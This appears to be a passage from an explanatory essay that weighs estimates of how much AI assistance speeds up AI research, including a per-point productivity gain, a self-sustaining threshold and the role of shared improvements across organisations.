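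Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since February 2025. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. But feedback can still speed up progress below that threshold. If these numbers stayed constant, feedback would eventually make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast as growth in other inputs alone would.

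The 9% is a rough estimate based on a survey in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They divide that gain by the 16-point improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, although the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain were only twofold, the estimate would be about 4% per point.

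The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. The conclusion that AI research isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration is therefore reasonable but far from secure.

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But new algorithms may work well only with more computing power, and researchers need computing power to test them. Better data may also be hard to get. Progress could speed up much more in areas where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics, than elsewhere. This possibility is close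 to Byrnes's point about judgement.

Measuring one company at a time could also miss part of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a formal model in which organisations that share improvements can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Hanson likewise expected shared content to matter more than any one project's insight, but in this model sharing makes the acceleration possible.
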